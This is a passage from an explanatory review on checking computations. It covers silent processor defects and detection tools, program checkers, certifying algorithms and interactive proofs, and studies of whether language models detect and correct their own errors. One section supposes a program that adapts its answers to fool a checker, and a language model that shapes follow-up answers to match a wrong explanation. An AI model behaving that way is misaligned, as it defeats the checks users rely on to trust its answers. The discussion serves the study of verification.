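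Alibaba used 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer and ran each for the same amount of time. In one environment with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the programs never found an error. Wang and colleagues therefore propose giving more time to tests that have found errors before. This speeds up the search for familiar defects but leaves less time for unfamiliar ones. They also propose reducing a processor's workload when it gets too hot, which makes errors that appear only at high temperatures less likely but doesn't find the defect that causes them.

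Another approach is to generate the tests automatically. Google's SiliFuzz, which Serebryany and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses fuzzing, which generates many varied inputs in the hope that some will cause a failure. Its inputs are short sequences of processor instructions. SiliFuzz first runs them on an emulator, a program that imitates a processor, and favours sequences that reach new parts of the emulator's code. It then runs them on real processors and checks the results against the expected ones. This method can generate tests without the manufacturer's confidential designs. But a sequence that reaches new code in the emulator may not exercise a new part of the chip, and the emulator contains none of the physical defects, such as weak transistors, that the tests are meant to find.

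### Running each instruction twice

Another drawback of comparing results with stored answers is that the program must give the same output every time. Much real software does not, because its output depends on network traffic or on the timing of several threads (streams of instructions that run side by side). In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) describe a tool from Stanford and Google that avoids this problem. It modifies a program to carry out individual instructions twice in the same thread and compare the results. If the original program adds two numbers, the modified one adds them again and reports an error if the sums differ. Nobody needs to know the right sum, so almost any program can serve as a test.

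Running instructions twice would not have caught the Pentium fault, because the same division always gave the same wrong quotient. Vavelidou and colleagues call such an error consistent. An error is inconsistent if the same instruction with the same inputs can give different results at different times. Apart from defects that make the program hang or crash, running instructions twice can reveal only inconsistent errors.

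A permanent defect can give varying results because the state of the processor around it changes. The team demonstrated this by simulating a simple processor with one signal permanently stuck, so that it always indicated that the next instruction's first input was ready. The program loaded two numbers from memory and multiplied them twice. The first multiplication went ahead before one of the numbers had arrived and used a zero in its place. By the second, the number had arrived, so the product was right. A commercial processor does far more at once and has several circuits that can do the same job, so two runs of an instruction can differ in more ways.

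The team started from cpu-check, a set of Google test programs with their own checks, such as encrypting and decrypting data or comparing results between cores. They ran the modified tests on over 3,000 servers that Google had taken out of service because of suspected or confirmed defects. The duplicated instructions exposed 89 defective servers, 39% more than the 64 exposed by the original checks.

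| Result on the same test programs | Servers |
| --- | --- |
| Both kinds of check found an error | 58 |
| Only the duplicated instructions did | 31 |
| Only the original checks did | 6 |

Ordinary programs, which had no checks of their own, exposed another 11 defective servers after being modified in the same way. In a separate comparison of servers that had run both kinds of test, the modified cpu-check found 71 defective ones and SiliFuzz found 42.

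On the 14 defective servers that the team studied most closely, one of the two copies was usually right, but in 24% of the mismatches both were wrong in different ways. The second copy probably used the same faulty circuit as the first, yet the check still caught the error. Sometimes the program must do more to make the two runs differ. If it stores a number and reads it straight back, the number usually comes from a small buffer near the core and may never pass through the faulty part. The tool can therefore clear nearby copies of the number and force a read from main memory. One server's defect appeared only with this option, which made the tests about 40 times slower. Repeating only the arithmetic roughly doubled the running time.

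Vavelidou and colleagues argue that so many of the surviving defects are inconsistent because factory tests remove most of the consistent ones. A consistent error appears whenever an instruction gets the inputs that trigger it, whatever else the processor is doing, so a simple test can find it. An inconsistent error also needs a particular sequence of events beforehand. When the team reran single instructions that had failed, looping them for 100 hours with the same inputs, the error recurred on only one server.

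The argument is plausible, but it does not show that consistent errors are rare. The inputs that cause them may be rare. Core 59 got the same powers of 1.1 wrong every time, and the core in the encryption case must have repeated its error exactly for the decryption to work. If the individual instructions were as repeatable as the whole calculations, running each one twice would have revealed no errors. A test that encrypts and decrypts on the same core would also miss the encryption fault, so we can't use the comparison with cpu-check to estimate how common such faults are. Google had also picked out the servers using other tests, crashes and customers' complaints, so they are not a random sample.

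Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found that tests which exposed a defect used the faulty instruction far more often than tests which missed it. But in 13 of the 22 cases the ITHICA team could examine, some other test used the faulty instruction more often and still passed. Both findings can be right, because heavy use can raise the error rate on a given chip even if it does not reliably predict which test will catch the defect. Alibaba's engineers saw more errors when the processor was busier, even though they kept the temperature almost constant. Chip users would therefore be unwise to rely on a short loop that repeats one instruction as fast as possible.

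The team had set aside 20 servers that had each failed a test from Google or the manufacturer. It spent over 2,000 hours testing each one, and six did not fail again.

### Checking the work on another core

A test can show that a processor is defective today, but not whether it gave a customer a wrong answer last month. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks an application's calculations while it runs. The system repeats selected operations on a different core and compares the results, so it can catch an error that one core makes consistently if the other core is healthy.

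Repeating the whole application would take too much computation, so Orthrus repeats only the parts that work on users' data, such as adding a record to a database. Programmers mark these parts in the code. Each time one runs, Orthrus logs its inputs and outputs and keeps the old versions of any data it changed. A second core can then redo the operation from the same starting point, without making the application wait. For the rest of the program, which receives requests and passes data along, Orthrus uses checksums to detect changes to the data.

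If the application produces work faster than the checking cores can repeat it, Orthrus checks a sample. It gives priority to operations it has not checked recently, on the assumption that faults recur, and to operations that use error-prone instructions, such as floating-point ones. Liu and colleagues tested Orthrus by injecting errors into four applications. It detected 87% of the resulting data corruptions with one checking core, 91% with two and 96% with four. The applications ran 2% to 6% slower and used about a quarter more memory on average. The slowdown does not include the work of the checking cores, which a company could use for something else.

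Most of these rates reflect how much Orthrus had time to check. Even with as many checking cores as the application used, it missed 1% to 3% of corruptions, depending on the type of error. The team also ran a full copy of each application on a separate server. Almost all the corruptions that the full copy caught and Orthrus missed began in parts of the program that Orthrus does not repeat. For example, a faulty comparison might make a database look up a record when the user had asked to add one. The second core would repeat the lookup and get the same result, so Orthrus would miss the error.

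Orthrus also misses an error if both cores make the identical error. Liu and colleagues call this unlikely, but their results do not test that claim because the errors they injected imitated a single faulty core. Alibaba found that the defect affected every core in about half of its faulty processors. In some of these, the cores' error rates differed by several orders of magnitude, which makes a matching error at the same moment less likely, though an error that every core made repeatably would go undetected. Checking on a different processor would be safer. The full copy on a separate server detected 98% to nearly 100% of the corruptions, but it roughly doubled the time and memory required.

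## When can an untrusted program be used to check itself?

Warmbrand (2003) points out in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that running a program on a second machine does not reveal a bug in the program itself, and that a second program may well contain the same mistake. In the 1980s, computer scientists began to design checks that could use the suspect program itself, and to prove how rarely a wrong answer would pass.

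### What a program checker must do

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, defined a program checker, which judges one output at a time. Suppose a program *P* should compute a function *f*, and a user has run it on an input *x*. The checker can run *P* on *x* and on any other inputs, and then outputs either CORRECT or BUGGY. It must meet two conditions:

- If *P* is right on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT.
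- If *P* is wrong on *x*, the checker outputs BUGGY.

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, where the user chooses *k*. With *k* = 20, the chance of a wrong verdict is less than one in a million. The probability comes from the checker's random choices, so the guarantee holds for every program and every input. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives a slightly stricter version, in which a perfect program always passes.

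If *P* is right on *x* but wrong on some other input, the checker may either accept *P*(*x*) or output BUGGY, because it may have run *P* on another input and found an error there. BUGGY therefore means that *P* has a bug, but not necessarily that *P*(*x*) is wrong.

A checker could meet both conditions by computing *f*(*x*) itself and comparing the result with *P*'s, but then the user would have to trust a second program that does the same job. To rule this out, Blum and Kannan required the checker to take much less time than computing *f*, not counting the time *P* takes when the checker calls it. Warmbrand explains that a check faster than any correct program for *f* must be doing something other than computing *f*.

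### Checking a program with its own answers

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Graphs with 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings, too many to try one by one. Suppose *P* decides whether two graphs, *G* and *H*, are isomorphic. If it outputs yes, the checker can use more calls to *P* to build a relabelling one point at a time, and then test it line by line. If *P* made an error along the way, the test fails.

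A "no" is harder to check because there is no relabelling to test. A research-grant summary on Grantome mentions a solution from interactive proofs. The checker picks *G* or *H* at random, scrambles its labels and runs *P* on the scrambled graph and *G*. If *P* is right on every input and *G* and *H* are not isomorphic, *P* answers "isomorphic" exactly when the checker picked *G*.

Suppose the "no" was wrong and the graphs are isomorphic. A scrambled copy of *G* then looks just like a scrambled copy of *H*, so *P*'s answer cannot depend on which one the checker picked. Each answer has a one-in-two chance of matching the pick, and the chance of 20 matches in a row is less than one in a million. The checker can therefore rely on its verdict even if it doesn't trust any of *P*'s answers.

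### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Some checks do not need to run the program again. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised one for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Take

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The product *AB* is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose a program outputs *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], with 51 instead of 50.

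The check picks a vector *r* (a column of numbers) at random from the four possible here, with each entry 0 or 1. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the product with *C* times *r*. If *C* is right, the two products must be equal.

| *r* | *B* times *r* | *A* times that | *C* times *r* | Error found? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
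| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

If *C* is wrong, at least half of the vectors expose the error. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. Then *D* has a nonzero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. The *i*th entry of *D* times *r* is *d* × *r*ⱼ plus terms that do not involve *r*ⱼ. Changing *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 and keeping the rest of *r* fixed changes this entry by *d*, so it cannot be zero both times. The vectors therefore form pairs that differ only in *r*ⱼ, and at least one vector in each pair exposes the error. One trial misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and *k* trials with independent vectors all miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

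Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the school method takes *n*³ multiplications of numbers. Each trial of the check takes at most 3*n*², because it only ever multiplies a matrix by a vector. When *n* is 1,000, that is 3 million against a billion. Twenty trials take 60 million, or 6% of the cost of multiplying again. (For the 2 × 2 example, multiplying again would be quicker.)

The vectors must be random. If the check always used (1, 1), it would compare only the row sums, and it would pass [[19, 22], [44, 49]] because 44 + 49 is also 93. With random vectors, each new trial gives another chance to catch the same error, unlike with the Jacobi check.

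### Correcting answers by random shifts

A checker can reject a wrong answer, but the user still needs the right one. For some functions, a program that is usually right can be used to find it. Linear functions, which satisfy *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*), are one example. Let *f*(*x*) be the last two digits of 37*x*, where *x* is a number from 0 to 99 and sums wrap round at 100. Suppose a program *P* computes *f* correctly except at 8, where it always gives 95 instead of 96, so rerunning it doesn't correct the error.

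Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way round this. They pick a random number *r* and compute *P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*). With *x* = 8 and *r* = 25, *P*(33) is 21 and *P*(25) is 25. The difference is −4, which wraps round to 96, the right answer. Only two of the 100 possible values of *r*, 0 and 8, give a wrong result, because both lead to a call to *P*(8).

Suppose *P* errs on a share *e* of its inputs. Since *r* is equally likely to be any number, so is *x* + *r*, and each call gives a wrong answer with probability *e*. At least one of the two calls is wrong with probability at most 2*e*, so each trial is right with probability at least 1 − 2*e*. If *e* is below a quarter, right results should outnumber wrong ones, and a majority vote over enough trials will almost certainly be right. In the example, one trial fails 2% of the time, while a majority vote over five trials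 fails about once in 13,000.

Random shifts, unlike the Pentium patch, work even when no one knows which inputs are safe, but they need more calls to *P*. Warmbrand's version for multiplication with remainders splits both numbers at random and makes four calls per trial. If *P* errs on no more than one input in 16, about 166 trials are enough to keep the chance of a wrong result below one in a million.

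The user also has to know that *e* is small. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-tester estimates it without a correct program for comparison. It picks random pairs of numbers and counts how often *P*(*x* + *y*) differs from *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*). But a program that gives the last two digits of 38*x* would pass every time, because that function is linear too. A second test therefore uses one known fact about the right function, that *f*(1) is 37. It checks whether *P*(*z* + 1) equals *P*(*z*) + 37 for random values of *z*, and the wrong program fails.

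The tester for multiplication with remainders should pass a program that errs on at most one input in 864 and fail one that errs on at least one in 16. It may pass or fail a program between these limits. Reducing the chance of a wrong verdict to one in a million takes about 17,500 rounds of the first test. The user has to run the tester only once for each program, as long as the hardware doesn't change. A processor that wears out later could raise *e* without anyone noticing.

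### Answers that come with a witness

Random shifts use only the program's outputs. A programmer who can change the program can also make it output evidence for each answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls this evidence a witness. A simple checker then tests whether the witness proves the answer.

The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both, is 18. A program can return the witness (4, −5) with this answer, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide this combination, so it cannot be larger than 18. The checker only has to check the arithmetic and confirm that 18 divides both numbers. If the program answers 9 instead, no witness will pass the check, because every such combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

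Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach after a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. One program tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that the program had classified as non-planar. They took some days to find the bug. The program had always supplied a drawing when it classified a graph as planar, but it supplied no evidence when it classified one as non-planar.

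They changed the program to point out a part of the graph that has one of two basic non-planar forms. One form consists of five points with a line between every pair. The other has two groups of three points, with a line from every point in one group to every point in the other. A theorem says that every non-planar graph contains one of these forms, possibly with extra points along the lines. The user doesn't need to know the theorem, only that a graph containing such a part cannot be planar.

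McConnell and colleagues say that, unlike Blum and Kannan, they insist that the program supply a witness. They also want checkers simple enough to trust, whereas they say Blum and Kannan allowed complicated checkers and assumed they were correct. A simple checker is also easier to verify formally. Rizkallah, in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, reports using a proof assistant to verify checkers from LEDA.

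Witnesses can take a long time to compute. When McConnell and colleagues wrote, the fastest certifying test of whether a graph stays connected after losing any two points took time proportional to the square of the number of points, while ordinary tests took time proportional to the size of the graph.

### Interactive proofs

The check on non-isomorphic graphs is an example of an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing power sends questions to a prover that may have unlimited power, and accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover has more than a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

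Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem in a very large class called PSPACE (*State of the Art Report*, 2023). PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The textbook chapter *Interactive Proofs* gives the example of showing that no assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. A satisfying assignment is easy to check, but computer scientists do not expect short written proofs that none exists.

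The verifier's questions must be random. If the prover could predict them, it could write out all its answers in advance, and the exchange would be no better than a written proof. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker that certifies its results through an interactive proof of this kind. A model checker is a program that tests whether a system's design has a stated property.

### Models that prove their answers

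In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to act as the prover. The model gives an answer, then replies to queries from a fixed verifier, which people have written and analysed in advance. Soundness means that, for every input and every model, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most some small number *s*. If the verifier accepts a given model's answer on a share *β* of inputs, which the researchers call the model's verifiability, the model is right on at least *β* − *s* of inputs.

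Verifiability is an average over the expected inputs, so it may be lower on unusual ones. Soundness holds for every input, so a user can rely on an accepted answer even if the model is poor. Ordinary test scores don't provide this assurance for a single answer.

Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. In Transcript Learning, it learns from records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), the model generates its own answers and proofs. When the verifier accepts, training makes the tokens the model produced in that exchange more likely, and when it rejects, nothing changes. The researchers prove that, on average, this moves the model in the direction that raises verifiability fastest:

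∇ver(*θ*) = E[Acc × Σ ∇ log *p*(token)]

*θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and ∇ is the direction of steepest increase. Acc is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. The sum runs over the model's tokens, and E is the average over inputs and exchanges. A model learns nothing this way if the verifier always rejects, so the researchers start with Transcript Learning.

They tested the methods on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using a small model with 6.3 million parameters. The proof was a pair of numbers like (4, −5) above, so the verifier never accepted a wrong answer.

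| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The false acceptance rate here is zero, but the false rejection rate can be high. After plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected about 39% of the right answers because their proofs were wrong. Only about 3% of the answers it rejected were wrong, so a rejection was weak evidence that the answer itself was wrong. RLVF reduced false rejections slowly, over four million training iterations. Adding intermediate steps of the standard calculation to the training records worked much better and took only 100,000 iterations. The models also proved more answers than they could have by carrying out only as many steps as their training records contained.

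The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce proofs, but the task doesn't require one, because Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly and the verifier could have used it. The approach would matter more for problems where finding an answer is much harder than checking its proof. Each model also proves answers to only one kind of problem, and Amit and colleagues leave a general self-proving model to future work.

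They regard the widely used method Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards (RLVR) as an implementation of RLVF. Both reward a model when an automatic check passes, but RLVR often checks the model's final answer against a stored one. This can make the model more accurate, but it gives the user no proof when a new question has no stored answer.

Other researchers have tried to replace the handwritten verifier with a trained one, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). This could extend the idea to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but someone then has to show that the trained verifier is sound. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a sound verifier can be learned from examples of correct reasoning. One result assumes a finite list of candidate verifiers, and the number of examples needed grows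 in proportion to the length of the list. The difficulty is then to draw up a list that contains a good verifier.

### What a free-text answer lacks

Suppose a user asks a language model why a company's sales fell last year, and the model replies with three paragraphs. That answer meets few of the conditions that the methods above require.

Checkers need an exact specification of a correct answer. Freivalds' check has one, since it tests whether the matrix *C* equals the product *AB*. There is no comparable specification for a correct explanation of falling sales. Even an exact specification may rest on an assumption that the checker does not test. McConnell and colleagues give the example of binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list. If the number is missing, the program gives two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger, as a witness, or evidence for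 its answer. Given the list 2, 8, 5, 9, a search for 5 stops between 2 and 8 and reports that 5 is missing. The witness passes the check even though 5 is in the list, because the list is not sorted.

The problem must also have structure that the check can use. A random shift turns a question about 8 into questions about 33 and 25, which are no more likely than any others to trigger the fault. Rephrasing the question might be the closest equivalent for a language model, but the new question is still about the same company, so a model that has the facts wrong may give the same wrong explanation each time. The user could not infer how often the model errs on these questions from its error rate across all questions.

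Some methods also require a program that does not adapt its answers to the checker. In the example with 37*x*, a program that stores its earlier inputs could subtract 25 from 33 to identify *f*(8) as the value the user wants. It could then answer 20 for 33 instead of 21, which makes the result 95 again, and adjust its answers for every other shift to give the same result. It could still pass the self-tester by answering correctly during the test. Blum and Kannan's definition excludes this by treating *P* as a fixed function, whose output depends only on the current input.

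A language model in a conversation is not a fixed function of the current question, because its earlier answers are part of its input. If a user asks follow-up questions to test an explanation, the model may give answers that match the explanation even if it is wrong. Starting a new conversation for each question removes this problem, though the model may still repeat an error it learned in training. Freivalds' check, witnesses and interactive proofs do not require a fixed function. They work even against a program designed to deceive, as long as it cannot predict any random choices the checker makes or see them too early.

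*Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses a system in which models propose one reasoning step at a time and a trained verifier accepts or rejects each step. The models may adapt to earlier verdicts, so one wrong verdict can change all their later proposals. The guarantee therefore requires the models to keep proposing good steps only until the first wrong verdict.

The last condition is a sound trusted base. For a certifying algorithm, this includes the checker, the machine that runs it and the argument that a valid witness proves the answer. With free text, the verifier is often a person or another language model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an earlier theory of people questioning a language model assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds of questions. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model verifier may reject sound arguments or miss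 flawed ones on subjects near the limit of its competence. The paper therefore measures how well its system's verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, and does not claim that the system is formally sound.

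## Can a language model tell when its own answer is wrong?

When nobody can write a checker for a question, the easiest verifier to use is the model that produced the answer. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how well this works, partly because they have measured different things. Some tested whether a model rates its correct answers higher than its wrong ones, while others tested whether its answers improve when it reviews and revises them.

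### The dispute of 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had models answer questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability a model gave to "true" tended to be higher when its answer was right, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, did best.

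For *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked a model to answer a question, look for problems in its answer and then try to improve it. The table shows the percentage of right answers on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of review | With the answer key |
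| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |

For the last column, the researchers used the answer key so that a model revised only its wrong answers. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on the same help, which raises the score even if the model only guesses. CommonSenseQA, for example, has five options per question. A program could start with 75.8% right and pick an untried option at random whenever the key marks an answer wrong. The first retry would fix a quarter of the wrong answers, adding about 6 points. Each later retry would add the same amount, so the score would reach 87.9% after two retries and 100% after four.

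Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles and planning problems in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*. One task was to colour the points of a graph so that no line joined two points of the same colour. GPT-4 succeeded on about 16% of the graphs at the first attempt. When it criticized and revised its own colourings, its success rate fell to about 2%, because it often rejected correct ones. When a program checked the colourings instead, the success rate rose to nearly 40%, and GPT-4 did no better with detailed feedback from the program than when it was only told to try again.

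In 2023, Tyen and colleagues asked models to find the first mistake in reasoning written by PaLM 2, a Google model. GPT-4 did best, finding it in about 53% of cases. Because the mistakes were another model's, the result shows that locating errors is hard in general, not just in a model's own reasoning.

Kadavath's and Huang's findings are compatible. Suppose a model revises every answer it rejects. With *p*, *a* and *r* as before, let *c* be the chance that revision fixes a rejected wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it spoils a rejected right one. Accuracy then changes by

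(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*c* − *p* × *r* × *b*

The first term is the gain and the second is the loss. A model can rate its right answers higher than its wrong ones on average and still lose accuracy by revising, especially if most of its answers were already right. With an answer key, *r* is zero, so there is no loss.

### Detecting, locating and correcting

In January 2026, Li measured the stages of self-correction separately. Three models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and Li then used only their wrong answers.

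| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Flagged as wrong | 17 | 137 | 15 |
| Fixed on one retry | 5 | 45 | 43 |
| Fixed with the model's own hint about the location | 8 | 26 | 19 |
| Fixed within three rounds | 6 | 114 | 90 |

GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its errors, but a model that called every answer wrong would have flagged all of them. The 82% figure is little evidence of how well GPT-3.5 verifies answers unless we also know how often it rejected correct ones. The gains over three rounds of revision have the same weakness, because the test started with only wrong answers and so couldn't measure how often revision would make a correct answer wrong.

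Li concludes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to fix. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, fixed the smallest share of its errors on one retry, 17%. But it made only 30 errors, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors, which is a doubtful way to learn how deep the errors were.

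Li writes that the location hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek fixed three more errors with them. The other two models fixed about half as many errors as they did without hints. Models improved when Tyen and colleagues gave them the true locations, so giving a wrong location may be worse than giving none.

In February 2026 Samanta and colleagues reported that models locate their errors better if they write their reasoning as separate steps. They prompt the model for one step at a time and number the steps. If a verifier rejects the answer, the model names the first wrong step. The system then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains. The team tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, on maths, science and common-sense questions.

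With numbered steps, the part that the system kept, before the step it blamed, was free of errors 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary reasoning. Continuing from an error-free start made a right answer two to four times as likely. The larger models usually pointed close to where three other language models located the error, rather than always blaming the first step, which would also leave an error-free start. However, those three models agreed on the exact step only about half the time.

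When an answer key was used to choose which answers to revise, the method raised accuracy by 20 to 40 points over ordinary reasoning. Part of this gain came from writing in steps, before any correction, and some probably came from extra tries. Samanta and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method genuinely self-corrects or just samples new answers in a more organized way.

Without the answer key, the models judged their own answers. They caught 68% of the wrong ones but also rejected 33% of the right ones. If 60 answers in 100 are right, such a verifier sends 27 wrong answers and 20 right ones for revision. In the experiment, revision fixed 6.2% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 10.9% of the initially right ones. The team also tried collecting nine verdicts on each answer.

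| Revise if | Wrong answers caught | Right answers left alone | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the single verdict is "wrong" | 68.3% | 66.9% | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| any of nine is | 94.6% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 21.4% |
| most of nine are | 70.2% | 69.9% | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| all nine are | 34.7% | 94.6% | 3.5% | 6.0% |

Voting made the verifier stricter or more lenient, but every voting rule spoiled a larger share of the right answers than it fixed of the wrong ones. Revision usually produced a small net gain once the system had a rule for when to give up. It went back to the first answer if the model rejected an answer but could not find a wrong step, or if the model was still rejecting its answers when the rounds ran out.

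### Checks in the middle of a chain of thought

In these experiments, researchers ask a model to review an answer it has already given. Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, also check their work along the way. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split 1,260 chains of thought into small steps and recorded which steps relied on, checked or contradicted which others. The chains came from three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and two ordinary ones (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3).

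The reasoning models checked intermediate steps about 19.1 times per chain of reasoning and finished answers 6.1 times. In one check of an intermediate step, a model working out the weight of a chemical group wrote 16 + 13 = 31, stopped, and changed it to 16 + 29 = 45. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most checks of a finished answer just restated it, whether or not the answer was correct.

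Some local checks lead to an explicit correction, and these seem to matter most. A judge model rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of their replacements as correct, so it must have accepted both steps in at least 48% of cases. One likely reason is that the judge was shown only the earlier steps that each step relied on, so it could accept a valid inference from a mistaken premise. The replacements also led to a right final answer more often than the originals (20% against 5%).

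A model's comments on a step also gave some indication of whether it was correct. Steps with favourable comments were correct 78% of the time, compared with 66% for steps with comments expressing doubt and 46% for steps with critical comments.

Most of the wrong steps (79.6%) had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6% contributed to an answer that was still right, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A verifier that rejects any chain containing a mistake would therefore reject many right answers.

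These links between steps are uncertain. Google's Gemini models identified them and scored 0.65 on a hand-labelled set, where 1 means no missing or spurious links. The study also did not test whether removing the checks would change the answers, so we don't know how many right answers depended on them.

### A signal just after the answer

A model may compute more about its answer than its words show. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order account of confidence, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. In a second-order account, a partly separate signal evaluates the answer after the choice.

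Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 45% to Sydney being the capital of Australia and 35% to Canberra, so it answers "Sydney". On a first-order account, the model checks its answer using the same probabilities, so Sydney still ranks first. On a second-order account, the model evaluates the finished answer separately, and this evaluation could favour Canberra. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to failing to recall a name but recognizing that a suggested one is wrong. They argue that a first-order system cannot detect its errors, but this seems too strong when there are many possible answers. A first-order system could flag "Sydney" as probably wrong because its probability is below 50%, even though it is the most likely answer.

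In the main experiment, Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer. It then saw the question and its answer in a new prompt, judged the answer with a yes or no, and gave a second answer. It always chose the most probable token, so a better second answer could not come from random sampling. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Gemma was a lenient verifier that confirmed 68% of its wrong answers, but it also confirmed 98% of its right ones, so revising the answers it rejected carried little risk. Per 1,000 answers, it rejected about 78 of the 245 wrong ones. Roughly a third of its revisions of wrong answers succeeded, which would add about 26 right answers. It rejected only about 15 right answers, so revising those could lose no more than 15. The measured gain was larger, 37 per 1,000, partly because Gemma also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just confirmed.

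The researchers used a score called AUROC to measure how well each signal predicted the yes or no. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen yes case and no case in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.67, and adding Gemma's stated confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers alone, token probability was no better than guessing (0.48), while stated confidence scored 0.74. This supports the second-order account, since stated confidence must reflect something besides the signal that selected the answer.

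The researchers then looked for that signal inside the model. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, the token's internal state. In the prompt, a line break separated the answer from the request to verify it. A token's state can depend only on the text up to that point, so the state at the line break could reflect the question and the answer but not the request. A linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers with weights learned from examples, predicted the verdict from this state.

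| What the score predicts (Gemma, trivia) | Best combination of outward signs | Probe at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Yes or no, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first two rows show that Gemma's verdict is largely fixed before anyone asks for it, but not that the verdict is right. The probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence was no better than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with scores of 0.74 and 0.76.

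The last row covers the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed, while the probe did slightly better than chance. In Qwen, the probe scored 0.68, against 0.58 for stated confidence and verdict strength. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model's internal state contains information about whether it can supply the right answer. The effect is modest and may be specific to a task. A probe trained on trivia scored only 0.55 on judging how two sentences were logically related.

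### Wrong answers that Gemma had not produced

In another test, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions: one plausible, one clearly wrong but on the right topic, and one unrelated. Gemma judged these and its own answers, all labeled "the candidate's answer".

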